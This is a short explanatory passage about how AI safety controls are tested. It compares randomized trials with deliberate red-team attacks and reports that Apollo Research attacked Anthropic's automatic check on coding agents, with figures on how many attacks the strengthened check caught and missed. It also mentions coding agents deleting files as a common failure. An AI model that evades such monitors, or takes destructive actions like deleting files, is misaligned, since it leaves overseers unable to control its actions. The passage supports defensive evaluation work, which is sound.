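AI companies could run such trials more easily than hospitals, because they can switch a control on for a random half of sessions and collect thousands of results in a day. These trials can show whether a control prevents common failures, such as deleted files, but not whether it prevents a catastrophe, because no company would leave half its sessions unprotected and wait for one to happen. To test a control against catastrophes, a company has to attack it deliberately, with and without the change it wants to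 test.

Anthropic did this with its automatic check on coding agents. Apollo Research attacked the check, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo attacked again with examples Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Testing the change by itself showed both effects. Anthropic then stopped asking most users to approve every action, but it still hands control back to a person after three blocked actions in a row and advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
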